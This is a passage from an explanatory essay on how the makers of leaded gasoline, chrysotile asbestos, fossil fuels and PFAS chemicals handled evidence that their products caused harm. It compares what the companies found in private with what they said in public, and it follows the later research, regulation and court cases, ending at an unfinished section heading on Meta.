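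This was a fair reading of thin evidence, not a finding that the fuel was safe. Others soon called it safe, including the Federal Trade Commission, which in 1936 ordered a competitor to stop criticizing leaded gasoline and described the fuel as "entirely safe" for motorists and the public.

The Public Health Service never carried out the follow-up. Kehoe argued that since the committee had found no immediate danger, further studies should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned", and the industry did pay for them. Ethyl, GM and DuPont gave an initial $130,000 for a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe directed it while serving as Ethyl's medical director. The university paid him one dollar a year and the industry paid the rest of his salary. He once told the university's president that the laboratory was "the only source of new information on this subject". In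 1966 he told a Senate committee that makers and distributors of lead additives had financed most of the research on lead in the general population.

For about forty years the lead industry faced few independent results. Tobacco companies never had such control over research, because universities and charities studied smoking from the start and the companies had to dispute their findings. About thirty years after the conference, Kehoe wrote in *Tetraethyl Lead* that only a few people still seemed concerned about the problem. By then American manufacturers were using more than 100,000 tons of lead a year to make the additive.

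### "Normal" lead

Kehoe answered criticism of his comparison groups by testing people who lived farther from industry, farmers in a village outside Mexico City. He found lead in their food, utensils and excreta. He concluded that lead is a natural part of the human body, which normally gets rid of as much as it takes in, and that poisoning begins only above a threshold. He said doctors had not found poisoning in small children below 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood.

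Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was using lead in minerals to date the Earth, but stray lead kept contaminating his samples. He developed extremely clean methods to keep it out and began to investigate where it came from. In a 1965 paper, he estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. He estimated the natural level of lead in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic meter. City air contained more than one microgram per cubic meter, about 2,000 times as much.

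Kehoe had reasoned that because everyone had lead in their bodies, its presence was natural and ordinary levels were harmless. Patterson's figures showed that lead was in everyone because industry had contaminated everyone, including the people Kehoe had treated as unexposed. Comparing two contaminated groups hides the harm from lead, just as comparing heavy smokers with moderate smokers would understate the danger of smoking. Patterson proposed calling the usual levels "typical" and keeping "natural" for those that existed before pollution.

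His measurements did not show that typical lead levels made anyone ill. Levels a hundred times the natural amount could still be too low to cause harm, and natural levels are not necessarily safe. But the industry could no longer argue that lead levels were safe because they were typical. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, recommended publishing it so that others could see its faults, writing that it "must be faced and demolished".

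### Teeth, blood and the end of leaded gasoline

The United States began phasing down leaded gasoline partly because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, which GM announced in 1970 that it would fit to its cars to clean the exhaust. When the EPA also limited lead in gasoline to protect health, Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing that lead in the air had not poisoned anyone. They eventually lost in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). J. F. Cole, a defender of the fuel, correctly wrote in 1975 that nobody can be absolutely certain that any substance is safe. He went on to call ignorance of lead's effects "a reason for continued research but not a reason for stringent restrictions".

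In 1979, the physician Herbert Needleman published evidence that lead harmed children. He measured lead in milk teeth, which preserve a record of past exposure, and compared the levels in more than 2,000 children with their later development. Children with more lead in their teeth tended to have lower IQs, with an average loss of about five points, according to his later account with Gee.

The effect that the industry called small may be small for one child, but it is large for a population. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3 percent of children score below 70. If every score fell by five points, that share would rise to about 4.8 percent, and the share scoring above 130 would drop from 2.3 to about 1 percent.

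Needleman's study left some room for doubt, because children with more lead in their teeth may differ from others in ways that also affect IQ, and the lead could have come from old paint rather than exhaust. The phase-down provided better evidence about the source. Between 1976 and 1980, refiners halved the amount of lead they put into American gasoline, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. Later studies found effects on children's IQ below 10 micrograms per deciliter of blood, about an eighth of the level Kehoe had defended.

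In 1986 the EPA cut the lead allowed in American gasoline to a tenth of a gram per gallon, and a ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles followed in 1996. Refiners replaced lead with other additives, including MTBE, which later polluted groundwater. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021.

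## Why is chrysotile asbestos still defended as safe?

Producers of chrysotile, or white asbestos, have a better scientific argument than the makers of cigarettes or leaded gasoline had. They say their fiber is much less dangerous than other kinds of asbestos, and they may well be right for at least one of the cancers it causes. But a less dangerous fiber can still kill many people if enough of them breathe it.

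### Two families of fiber

Asbestos is the commercial name for six minerals that split into thin, heat-resistant fibers. Chrysotile has curly fibers and belongs to the serpentine family. The other five are amphiboles, which have straight, needle-like fibers. Companies sold large amounts of two amphiboles, crocidolite (blue asbestos) and amosite (brown asbestos). A third, tremolite, is often an impurity in chrysotile. According to *The Case for a Global Ban on Asbestos*, all the asbestos in use today is chrysotile.

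Asbestos fibers can cause asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and cancers of the lung, larynx and ovary. They also cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs. Australians with mesothelioma live for an average of 11 months after diagnosis, and symptoms typically appear 20 to 40 years after exposure, according to the *Chrysotile Asbestos Factsheet* (2025) from Australia's asbestos safety agency. Because of this delay, a factory can give many of its workers a fatal disease and still operate for 20 years before the first case appears.

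### What the companies held back

In 1918 an American journal described changes in the X-rays of 15 people who had worked with asbestos. American and Canadian insurers soon began refusing to cover asbestos workers, as *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* recounts.

On October 1, 1935, Sumner Simpson, the president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Vandiver Brown, the chief lawyer of its larger competitor Johns-Manville: "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." *Five Decades of Deceit*, a law firm's collection of company letters, includes another passage in which Simpson praised a trade magazine for being "very decent about not re-printing the English articles" on asbestosis. Brown agreed that the disease should get "the minimum of publicity". Simpson's letter stayed in a vault for 42 years, according to *The Less Said About Asbestos, the Better*,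 a podcast episode sponsored by another law firm.

The two men were discussing asbestosis, not cancer, and anyone in Britain could read the articles. They were keeping known facts from spreading in the United States, not hiding a discovery. The companies came closer to hiding a discovery at the Saranac Laboratory, a lung disease research center in upstate New York.

In November 1936, nine companies, including Simpson's and Brown's, agreed to pay the laboratory about $5,000 a year for animal experiments. The contract, quoted in another episode of Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making, made the results the "property of those advancing the required funds" and allowed publication only "if deemed desirable". In February 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, reported malignant tumors in nine of 11 mice that had inhaled chrysotile.

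Eleven mice is a small sample, and Gardner recommended leaving the cancers out of the report to the sponsors, so the companies did not simply silence a scientist eager to publish. But the result was alarming enough to repeat at once with more animals. *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (Schepers, 1995) reports that the sponsors refused further involvement. The laboratory did not start the larger study Gardner had designed until 1951, after his death. The study used cancer-resistant mice, and those that inhaled chrysotile still had 5.7 times the tumor risk of the controls.

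The sponsors had meanwhile been reviewing the laboratory's other findings. In October 1948, an executive at one of them wrote Brown a confidential letter thanking him for a copy of the laboratory's report and for his comments on it (catalogued as Keasbey & Mattison, *Saranac Laboratory Report on Asbestos Dust Experiments*, 1948). The version the laboratory published in 1951 did not mention the mouse cancers.

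Gerrit Schepers, a doctor working for the South African government, saw slides of the tumors when he visited the Saranac laboratory in 1949. He also found a file on 11 cancers among Quebec asbestos workers. Two company doctors in Quebec then told him they knew of only six lung cancers among about 6,000 workers. They may well have been sincere, but they treated only current employees, and asbestos cancers usually appear decades after exposure, when many workers have retired. The mining association's lawyer was collecting the cases among retired men and had taken those 11 cases to Saranac in confidence. When Schepers returned to the laboratory, its new director reprimanded him for mentioning the cancers in Quebec, and the slides had disappeared from the files.

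Schepers published this account more than 40 years later, partly to defend Gardner against a suggestion that the tumors were benign, but he had Gardner's handwritten notes to support it. In *The silence*, Lilienfeld (1991) also concludes that the industry and many of its insurers "systematically developed and then suppressed" evidence that asbestos causes cancer.

The secrecy could only delay the evidence. In 1955 Richard Doll, who had already linked smoking to lung cancer, reported on 113 men who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with 0.8 expected from the rate among men in general, as *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* recounts. After that, producers could hardly deny that asbestos caused cancer, but they could still argue about which kind was responsible.

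### The defense at its strongest

Defenders of chrysotile first argue that the lungs clear it. David Bernstein, a toxicologist whose work asbestos producers have helped to fund, had rats inhale chrysotile for six hours a day over five days, then counted the fibers left in their lungs over the following year. He focused on fibers longer than 20 micrometers, which are too long for the lung's scavenger cells to swallow. Half of the long fibers from a Canadian mine were gone within about 11 days, and half of those from a Brazilian mine within little more than a day. Long amphibole fibers take more than a year to decline by half.

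Evidence from people supports the same conclusion. Researchers found that 88 percent of the mineral fibers in the lungs of miners and mill workers from Thetford Mines in Quebec were tremolite and only 4 percent were chrysotile, although the workers had inhaled far more chrysotile than tremolite.

That finding led to the second argument, known as the *amphibole hypothesis*, which holds that tremolite, not chrysotile, may have caused the miners' cancers. A Canadian consulting firm's study, *Associated minerals in chrysotile deposits and their potential health risks* (2025), confirms that tremolite contaminates some chrysotile. The firm dissolved the chrysotile in samples from several mines and counted the fibers that remained. Tremolite and the closely related actinolite made up more than 1 percent of one sample from Quebec's Bell mine, but only about 0.1 parts per million of the main grade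 from Minaçu in Brazil.

The third argument is that *controlled use* keeps doses low. Clément Godbout, president of Canada's federally funded Chrysotile Institute, blamed past disease on amphiboles and on dusty practices such as blowing asbestos onto walls as insulation. He considered chrysotile, properly used, a cost-effective ingredient for cement water pipes in poorer countries (Renner 2007, *Policy*). Cement does hold the fibers in place while it is intact.

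If all three arguments are right, a worker who handles clean chrysotile in a modern factory faces little danger. Each argument has some evidence behind it, unlike the cigarette makers' suggestion that viruses cause lung cancer.

Bernstein's experiments were too short to support that conclusion. A rat can live for two years or more, so five days of dust followed by a year of clean air is a poor test of lifetime exposure. The experiments measured how long fibers lasted in the lungs, not whether the animals developed cancer. A worker also inhales new fibers every shift. If half the fibers disappear every 11 days and the worker inhales the same amount daily, the lungs eventually hold about 16 days' worth of fibers for as long as the work continues.

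The fibers may also leave the lungs without leaving the body. Arthur Frank, a public health scientist who has testified in hundreds of asbestos lawsuits, made this objection in Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*. Researchers have found chrysotile in the pleura, the lining of the lungs where mesothelioma often begins. *The Effects of the Inhalation of Asbestos in Rats* notes that a very fine chrysotile was the most carcinogenic material its researchers had injected into rats' chests. Injection bypasses the lungs' defenses, so this result shows that chrysotile can cause cancer in rats when it reaches the lining, but not how much of it gets there.

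The amphibole hypothesis is hard to test because chrysotile thought to be pure may contain other minerals. If tremolite is to blame, people who inhaled chrysotile without it should not have developed mesothelioma. Researchers have reported typical asbestos diseases among workers in Italy, China and Zimbabwe whose chrysotile they considered free of amphiboles. But the Canadian firm found traces of tremolite in chrysotile from Zimbabwe, and long fibers of another mineral, diopside, in chrysotile from the Italian mine at Balangero. Laboratory experiments have a similar problem. *Low Exposures to Amphibole or Serpentine Asbestos in Germline Bap1-mutant Mice* reports that small injected doses of chrysotile caused mesothelioma in mice genetically susceptible to it. The researchers used one of the standard research batches prepared in the 1960s, and the Canadian firm found both tremolite and amosite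 in the two chrysotile batches from that series.

Miners and builders, however, inhale chrysotile as it is mined and sold, not the purified form used in laboratories. The standard batch of Quebec chrysotile contained about 12.5 million long tremolite fibers per gram. Even if tremolite were proven to have caused all the cancers, chrysotile contaminated with it would still be unsafe, and the proof would be a good reason to close the most contaminated mines.

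Controlled use depends on people the producer cannot supervise. A factory can filter its air, but it cannot control how a roofer saws through an asbestos cement sheet 30 years later or stop a storm from breaking the sheet. *Global Asbestos Disaster* describes how chrysotile's defenders took the phrase "safe use of asbestos" out of context from a 1986 treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards. In 2006 the ILO's members resolved that nobody should cite the treaty to justify continued asbestos use.

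### What is settled and what is open

Chrysotile causes cancer. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO), classifies all forms of asbestos as carcinogenic to humans, its highest category. It considers the evidence convincing for mesothelioma and for cancers of the lung, larynx and ovary. The WHO recommends ending the use of all asbestos.

Scientists still disagree about how potent chrysotile is relative to the amphiboles, and about how the risk changes at low doses. The best-known estimates come from John Hodgson and Andrew Darnton, statisticians at Britain's workplace safety regulator, who in 2000 combined studies of exposed workers. They estimated that, at equal exposure, the mesothelioma risk was roughly 100 times as high for amosite as for chrysotile, and roughly 500 times as high for crocidolite. For lung cancer, they thought the amphiboles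 were 10 to 50 times as potent as chrysotile.

Suppose every worker inhales air containing one fiber per milliliter for 25 years, and 5 percent of them would die of lung cancer even without asbestos exposure. Hodgson and Darnton estimate that each year at that level gives a worker about a 0.5 percent chance of dying of mesothelioma if the fiber is crocidolite, and a 0.001 percent chance if it is chrysotile. Each year also raises the risk of lung cancer by about 5 percent of its usual level for crocidolite and 0.1 percent for chrysotile. The table compares 10,000 crocidolite workers with 10 million chrysotile workers.

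| Fiber | Workers | Mesothelioma deaths | Extra lung cancer deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crocidolite | 10,000 | 1,250 | 625 | 1,875 |
| Chrysotile | 10,000,000 | 2,500 | 12,500 | 15,000 |

In this example crocidolite is 125 times as deadly to each worker, but chrysotile kills eight times as many people because a thousand times as many inhale it. The numbers of workers are invented, and the risk estimates are among those most favorable to chrysotile. With Hodgson and Darnton's highest reasonable estimate for lung cancer, chrysotile would kill 65,000 people.

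The estimates are rough because few of the original studies measured dust well, and Hodgson and Darnton had to guess some of the missing figures. They later lowered their estimate of the gap between chrysotile and the amphiboles. Some researchers think much of the remaining gap reflects poor measurement of exposure rather than a difference between the fibers.

The calculation also assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, which nobody has confirmed at low doses. Researchers have not found a level of exposure below which asbestos is harmless, but they could easily miss one. If a year at one fiber per milliliter causes mesothelioma in one worker in 100,000, a study of 100,000 workers with that exposure would find one case on average. Producers can therefore always say that no one has shown harm at the doses they recommend.

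### The Marshville plant and the American ban

Better estimates of potency require studying workers who inhaled only one type of fiber, and such groups are rare. In 2020 the EPA relied partly on a study that included a textile plant in Marshville, North Carolina, which had processed chrysotile. Consultants who testify for companies in asbestos lawsuits urged the agency to drop the data, saying the plant had also processed amphiboles. If they were right, the agency might be attributing harm to chrysotile that was caused by the more potent amphiboles.

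*Manufactured doubt and the EPA 2020 chrysotile asbestos risk assessment* reexamines the evidence on the Marshville plant and concludes that it probably processed neither amosite nor crocidolite. The paper also accuses the consultants of manipulating information to create doubt. The first claim is better supported than the second. The consultants had a financial interest in the answer, but their question was legitimate, and a weak argument from a paid expert does not prove bad faith. If the consultants had been right about Marshville, the EPA would have had less reason to trust its estimate of chrysotile's potency, but still no reason to doubt that chrysotile causes cancer.

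In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile in the United States, including brake parts, gaskets and the diaphragms that some chemical plants use to make chlorine. The phase-out periods range from months to years. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) recounts how the agency began to reconsider the rule in 2025 but dropped the effort that July.

Chemical industry associations challenged the EPA's asbestos ban in court because they thought it went too far, while a steelworkers' union and a group of health organizations, doctors and firefighters sued because they thought it did not go far enough. On November 19, 2026, the federal appeals court that had struck down an earlier asbestos ban in 1991 dismissed all of the challenges. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote for the court that none of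 the challengers had properly shown that the rule injured them or their members. The industry associations had not identified their members. The ban remains in force, but the court did not rule on the EPA's evidence. The rule does not address the asbestos already in American buildings.

### Who still mines it, and how many people die

Russia and Kazakhstan are the main exporters of chrysotile and accounted for as much as 70 percent of world production in 2017. China and Brazil also mine it, though Brazil no longer allows its use at home.

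The most widely cited estimate is that workplace asbestos exposure killed about 219,000 people in 2016, or 63 percent of all those who died of occupational cancer. Another study from that year put deaths from asbestos-related diseases at 180,000 a year. Chrysotile's share can't be worked out from these totals alone, because they cover all types of asbestos and mostly reflect exposures from decades ago, when industry also used large amounts of crocidolite and amosite. Campaigners sometimes overlook this. In 2025 the aid group Union Aid Abroad told an international meeting that chrysotile causes 70 percent of all occupational cancers, which is more than the estimate for all types of asbestos together.

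The same delay means that a ban takes decades to reduce deaths. Australia banned chrysotile at the end of 2003, and about 4,000 people a year still die there of asbestos diseases. A country that is building with chrysotile today may have few deaths from it until the 2040s or later.

### The Rotterdam deadlock

The Rotterdam Convention is a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals. Once its members list a substance, exporters must get the importing country's informed consent before shipping it, though listing does not ban the trade. The treaty's scientific committee recommended listing chrysotile in 2005, and in 2006 the members agreed that it met the criteria. But listing requires consensus, so a single country can block it. The convention's *Chrysotile asbestos* page records nine failed attempts to list it between 2006 and 2023, and a tenth failed in 2025.

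Seven countries, including Canada, Russia, India and Iran, blocked the listing of chrysotile under the Rotterdam Convention in 2006, citing either scientific uncertainty or its usefulness. Canada objected again in 2011, along with Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Canada's last chrysotile mines closed that year, and in 2012 it stopped opposing the listing. The evidence against chrysotile had changed very little in that time, but Canada no longer had an industry to protect.

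At the meeting in May 2025, Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that chrysotile is harmful, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient. Zimbabwe wanted to postpone the matter until there was new evidence. *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Laos, Belarus, India and Kyrgyzstan pointed to chrysotile's importance for their economies. The European Union and more than 30 countries supported listing chrysotile, including Iran, which had blocked it in 2006.

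The economic argument is more honest, because other countries can weigh jobs and cheap building materials against deaths. But it is a weak objection to this treaty, which would let an importing country learn of the hazard and still buy chrysotile. Some trade unions told the meeting that the industry uses the failure to list chrysotile as evidence that people can use it safely. If so, exporting countries can block a listing, and their companies can then cite the lack of one to customers.

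Supporters of listing chrysotile have tried to get around the veto. In 2023 they proposed a separate list for blocked substances, which would have applied only to countries that accepted it, but they narrowly missed the three-fourths majority they needed. Two years later Kazakhstan proposed that members drop any item they had failed to settle after three regular meetings. A country could then have asked for more evidence at three meetings in a row and had the question removed from the agenda. *Outcomes of the Triple Conference of the Parties to the Chemical Conventions*, by the campaign group HEJSupport, gives chrysotile as an example of the items this could affect. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after debate, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

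## How far did firms' private findings differ from their public statements?

Asbestos producers kept unwelcome results out of print, but Exxon's scientists published many of theirs. From the early 1980s, they wrote papers on global warming that agreed with university research. Mobil later paid for newspaper advertisements that cast doubt on the same science, as did ExxonMobil after the two companies merged in 1999. The papers and advertisements survive, so researchers have been able to measure the difference between them.

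### What Exxon's managers heard

In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the company's Management Committee on the greenhouse effect, the warming caused when carbon dioxide from burning fuel traps heat in the atmosphere. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) recounts that one of his graphs, borrowed from the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell, showed that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. In a written version the next year, Black wrote that there might be five to ten years before hard decisions about energy became critical. He also stressed the shortcomings of climate models before showing their results.

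In 1982 Exxon's research arm prepared a briefing, marked as proprietary, that circulated widely among managers. Its best estimate was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C. It listed the melting of the Antarctic ice sheet, which could flood Florida and Washington, D.C., among "potentially catastrophic events". But it also said there was "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming", and that nobody was likely to detect a warming trend before 1995.

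Those statements are compatible because physics gave good reason to expect warming, but the warming by 1982 was too small to distinguish from natural temperature changes. In ten internal reports and one published paper from 1979 to 1985, Exxon's scientists estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, announced that scientists had detected a human influence on the climate.

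### Two plans for the public

In August 1988 J. M. Carlson, who worked in public affairs at Exxon, drafted a memo on the greenhouse effect. He recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about it and resist overstatement that could lead to "noneconomic development" of other energy sources. Much was still uncertain in 1988, two years before the IPCC's first report, so Exxon could have followed his advice and still made honest statements. However, he recommended the emphasis for its effect on energy policy.

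The uncertainty had narrowed considerably by April 1998, when the *New York Times* disclosed a draft plan from a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. The group, which included an Exxon lobbyist, wanted to keep the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions that governments had just agreed on. It wrote in its "Global Climate Science Communications Plan" that victory would come when "recognition of uncertainties becomes part of the 'conventional wisdom'". The group defined success by what the public believed, and none of its tests of victory depended on scientific findings. The draft does not show how much of the plan the industry carried out, which has to be judged from what the companies published.

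### Counting the doubts

When journalists reported on the internal papers in 2015, ExxonMobil posted some of them online and challenged readers to "make up your own mind". In response, Supran and Oreskes (2017) collected 187 documents for *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications such as speeches and pamphlets, and 36 *New York Times* advertorials (paid advertisements written like editorials).

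The two researchers coded each document by whether it acknowledged that global warming is real and caused by humans, expressed doubt about this, did both, or took no position. One of them coded all the documents. Both then separately coded a random sample of 36 and agreed on the overall position of 89 percent of them.

To allow for honest doubt, they also did not fault documents from 1990 or earlier for questioning whether the planet was warming, or documents from 1995 or earlier for questioning whether humans were responsible. The IPCC first reached those two conclusions in 1990 and 1995, respectively.

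Among documents that took a position, 83 percent of the peer-reviewed publications and 80 percent of the internal papers acknowledged human-caused warming. Of the advertorials, 12 percent did, and 81 percent expressed doubt. A 1997 advertorial called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action" and said, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

The 80 percent figure for Exxon's internal papers depends heavily on the allowance. Without it, only 17 percent of those papers simply acknowledged human-caused warming, 22 percent expressed only doubt, and 61 percent did both, as the 1982 briefing did. But nearly all the internal papers predate the IPCC's 1990 report, and most of the doubting advertorials came later, when the evidence was stronger. A company that followed the evidence would have expressed less doubt in 1997 than in 1982, yet the advertorials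 expressed more.

The peer-reviewed publications are a better comparison because they continued through the years of the advertorials and the allowance barely affects them. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the company's advertisements contradicted what its scientists were publishing.

### Scoring the forecasts

Six years later, Supran and Oreskes joined the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf to check whether Exxon's forecasts had come true. They found 16 temperature projections in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers, dated 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

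Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. They called a projection consistent with the observations if the uncertainty in the projected and observed rates of warming could explain the difference between them. Ten of the 16 projections passed, or 63 percent. Some documents gave high, middle and low versions of one forecast, and when the researchers counted each graph or table once, ten of 12 passed, or 83 percent. The widely quoted claim that 63 to 83 percent of the forecasts were accurate comes from these two counts.

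This test favors vague forecasts, because a projection with wide error bars is harder to contradict. The researchers therefore also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's error with the error of predicting no change. Suppose the world warms by 0.20°C per decade. A forecast of 0.25°C is off by 0.05°C, while a forecast of no warming is off by 0.20°C. The first error is a quarter of the second, so the score is 75 percent. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and one that does worse than assuming no change scores below zero.

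The 16 projections averaged 67 percent, and those from the company's own models averaged 72 percent. The graph in the 1982 briefing, which had no error bars, scored 82 percent but narrowly failed the consistency test. Eighteen academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007 averaged 69 percent. The warming projected by the company averaged 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C in the academic and government projections.

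These results establish that Exxon knew about as much as outside scientists did, but not that it had knowledge they lacked. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, and some of the internal ones reproduced other people's work. A forecast that turned out to be right may also have looked much less certain when it was new. The scores are most useful as evidence against the company's later claims that such models were worthless. In 1999, when Exxon's scientists had been making reasonably good climate projections for more than a decade, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that such projections rested on "completely unproven" models or "sheer speculation".

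### ExxonMobil's answers

In October 2015, ExxonMobil responded to the first news reports by saying that activists had "cherry-picked" statements to suggest that its researchers had reached definite conclusions decades earlier. It said the researchers had recognized that climate science was still developing, had "mirrored global understanding", and had published more than 50 peer-reviewed papers. Supran and Oreskes accept much of this as an accurate description of the company's scientific and internal documents, and say they never accused the company of suppressing research.

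ExxonMobil's defense that its researchers mirrored global understanding doesn't explain its advertisements, because those that contradicted that understanding would also have contradicted the researchers. After the 2017 study, the company went further and said that its statements "have been consistent with our understanding of climate science". This is hard to reconcile with the earlier defense, because few people who read a journal article by the company's scientists and one of its doubting advertorials would think they described the same state of knowledge.

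Publishing in journals is a good defense against a charge of secrecy, but it does little to rebut a charge of misleading the public, because far more people read the *New York Times* than a chapter in a government report on carbon dioxide.

Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, raised a more serious objection in the journal that had published the study. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. Exxon had written most of the internal papers, while Mobil had paid for the advertorials that appeared before the merger, so differences between the papers and those advertorials could not prove that either company had contradicted itself. According to Inside Climate News, in *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he also complained that Greenpeace, which campaigns against ExxonMobil, had selected the advertorials.

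Supran and Oreskes searched the newspaper's archive and examined 1,448 advertisements. Their 2020 addendum reports that, among advertorials that took a position, 72 percent expressed doubt between 1989 and 2004 and 51 percent did over all years, down from the 81 percent first reported. Swarup was therefore right that the first sample was incomplete, and the gap is somewhat smaller than it first seemed, though still very large.

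The best test is to compare each company's private findings with its own public statements. A 1995 primer that Mobil helped write for an industry coalition said that skeptics' theories did not offer "convincing arguments against the conventional model" of warming from greenhouse gases. Two years later, Mobil ran an advertorial saying that nobody knew what role those gases played. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) also quotes a 1983 Mobil report that described how warming might melt Arctic ice and warned that public concern could bring "restrictions on fossil fuel".

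Exxon published a pamphlet in 1996 that called the effect of fossil fuels on climate an "unproven theory". After Exxon merged with Mobil, Haroon Kheshgi, ExxonMobil's principal climate scientist, helped write the IPCC's 2001 summary for policymakers, which attributed most of the warming of the previous 50 years to human activities. In a speech the next year, Raymond said that ExxonMobil did not believe anyone had demonstrated the link between fossil fuels and warming.

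Each side also attacks the other's funding. ExxonMobil paid Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert on coding texts, for a review that found the 2017 study unreliable, and Swarup cited it without mentioning the payment. A Rockefeller charity that had urged state attorneys general to look into ExxonMobil helped pay for the 2017 study, and both its authors have given expert help in some lawsuits against oil companies. These ties are good reasons to check both sides' work. Readers can do this fairly easily for the study, since Supran and Oreskes published the quotations behind their coding.

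The company's remaining defense is that the forecasts were uncertain, but the uncertainty was about how much the planet would warm. Supran and colleagues found no document in which company scientists suggested that human-caused warming would not happen. In 2015 Rex Tillerson, Raymond's successor, said that "we do not really know" how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming, and going from 450 to 600 is about 0.42 of a doubling, so the range in Exxon's 1982 briefing implies at least 0.5°C of extra warming and as much as 1.3°C. Tillerson could fairly have said that nobody knew where in that range the warming would fall.

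### What the courts have and have not decided

ExxonMobil often cites its victory in a 2019 trial in New York. The state's attorney general had accused it of misleading investors about its "proxy cost" of carbon, an assumed future price on emissions that it used in planning. Justice Barry Ostrager ruled in *People v Exxon Mobil Corp* (2019) that the state had failed to prove any material misstatement that misled a reasonable investor. The next month, company lawyer Anderson (2020) told a federal appeals court that the verdict had "exonerated" ExxonMobil.

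The verdict cleared ExxonMobil of the charges, and Ostrager praised the care its employees took. But the case concerned accounting, and he did not decide whether the company had misled the public about climate science. According to Michigan Public's *Exxon climate predictions were accurate decades ago. Still it sowed doubt* (2023), he wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case".

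Massachusetts is suing ExxonMobil for deceiving consumers and investors. Kusnetz (2026) reported in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* that the state's attorney general filed previously undisclosed company documents in October 2026, with new details of internal deliberations.

Many similar suits depend on the outcome of *Suncor v. Boulder*, which is before the Supreme Court. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor under state law, alleging that they knowingly concealed the dangers of their products. Boulder wants the companies to pay for local damage from climate change. The companies argue that federal law, including the Constitution and the Clean Air Act, overrides such claims. Boulder disputes this and says the Court should not be hearing the case yet (Drugmand, 2026, *Climate Deception Suit Comes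 To The Supreme Court*).

On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court heard arguments on whether state law can decide who pays for climate damage. The ruling could decide whether more than two dozen other claims proceed, according to Kusnetz's *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (2026). It is expected before the summer of 2027, according to CU Boulder Today's *A landmark Boulder climate case is heading to SCOTUS* (2026). If the companies win, many of these suits may end without any court deciding whether oil companies deceived the public.

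### 3M, DuPont and PFAS

PFAS are synthetic chemicals that make pans nonstick and fabrics stain-resistant, and they break down extremely slowly. 3M made one of them, PFOA (also called C8), and sold it to DuPont, which used it to make Teflon. Unlike Exxon, these companies kept much of their own evidence of harm from outsiders.

Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil They Knew*, examined 39 industry documents from 1961 to 2006. The lawyer Robert Bilott had obtained them in litigation against DuPont over contaminated water. In 1961 DuPont's chief toxicologist reported that Teflon materials could enlarge the livers of rats at low doses, and advised handling them "with extreme care". By 1970 a laboratory that DuPont funded had found C8 highly toxic when inhaled. In 1980 DuPont told its employees that C8 had low toxicity, "like table salt".

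Around that time, the two companies learned that two of eight pregnant employees who had worked with C8 had babies with birth defects, but they did not publish the finding. The following year, an internal DuPont memo stated, "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8". If about 3 percent of all babies have a major birth defect, the chance of two or more among eight is about 2 percent. The finding was therefore evidence of a link, though far from proof, and a reason to study many more pregnancies.

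A panel of epidemiologists later studied people who had drunk contaminated water near a DuPont plant and found probable links between C8 and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer, but not birth defects. The early alarm about birth defects may well have been a false positive. But the companies could not have known that in 1981, and the workers could have used the information when deciding whether to keep handling C8. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay about $16.5 million to settle the EPA's claims that it had failed to report what it knew about C8's risks.

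Lawyers and then filmmakers selected the 39 documents before the researchers saw them, so nobody can use them to calculate how often the companies acknowledged harm in their files, a calculation Supran and Oreskes made for Exxon. The documents are still good evidence about particular findings and dates.

### Meta's studies of its users

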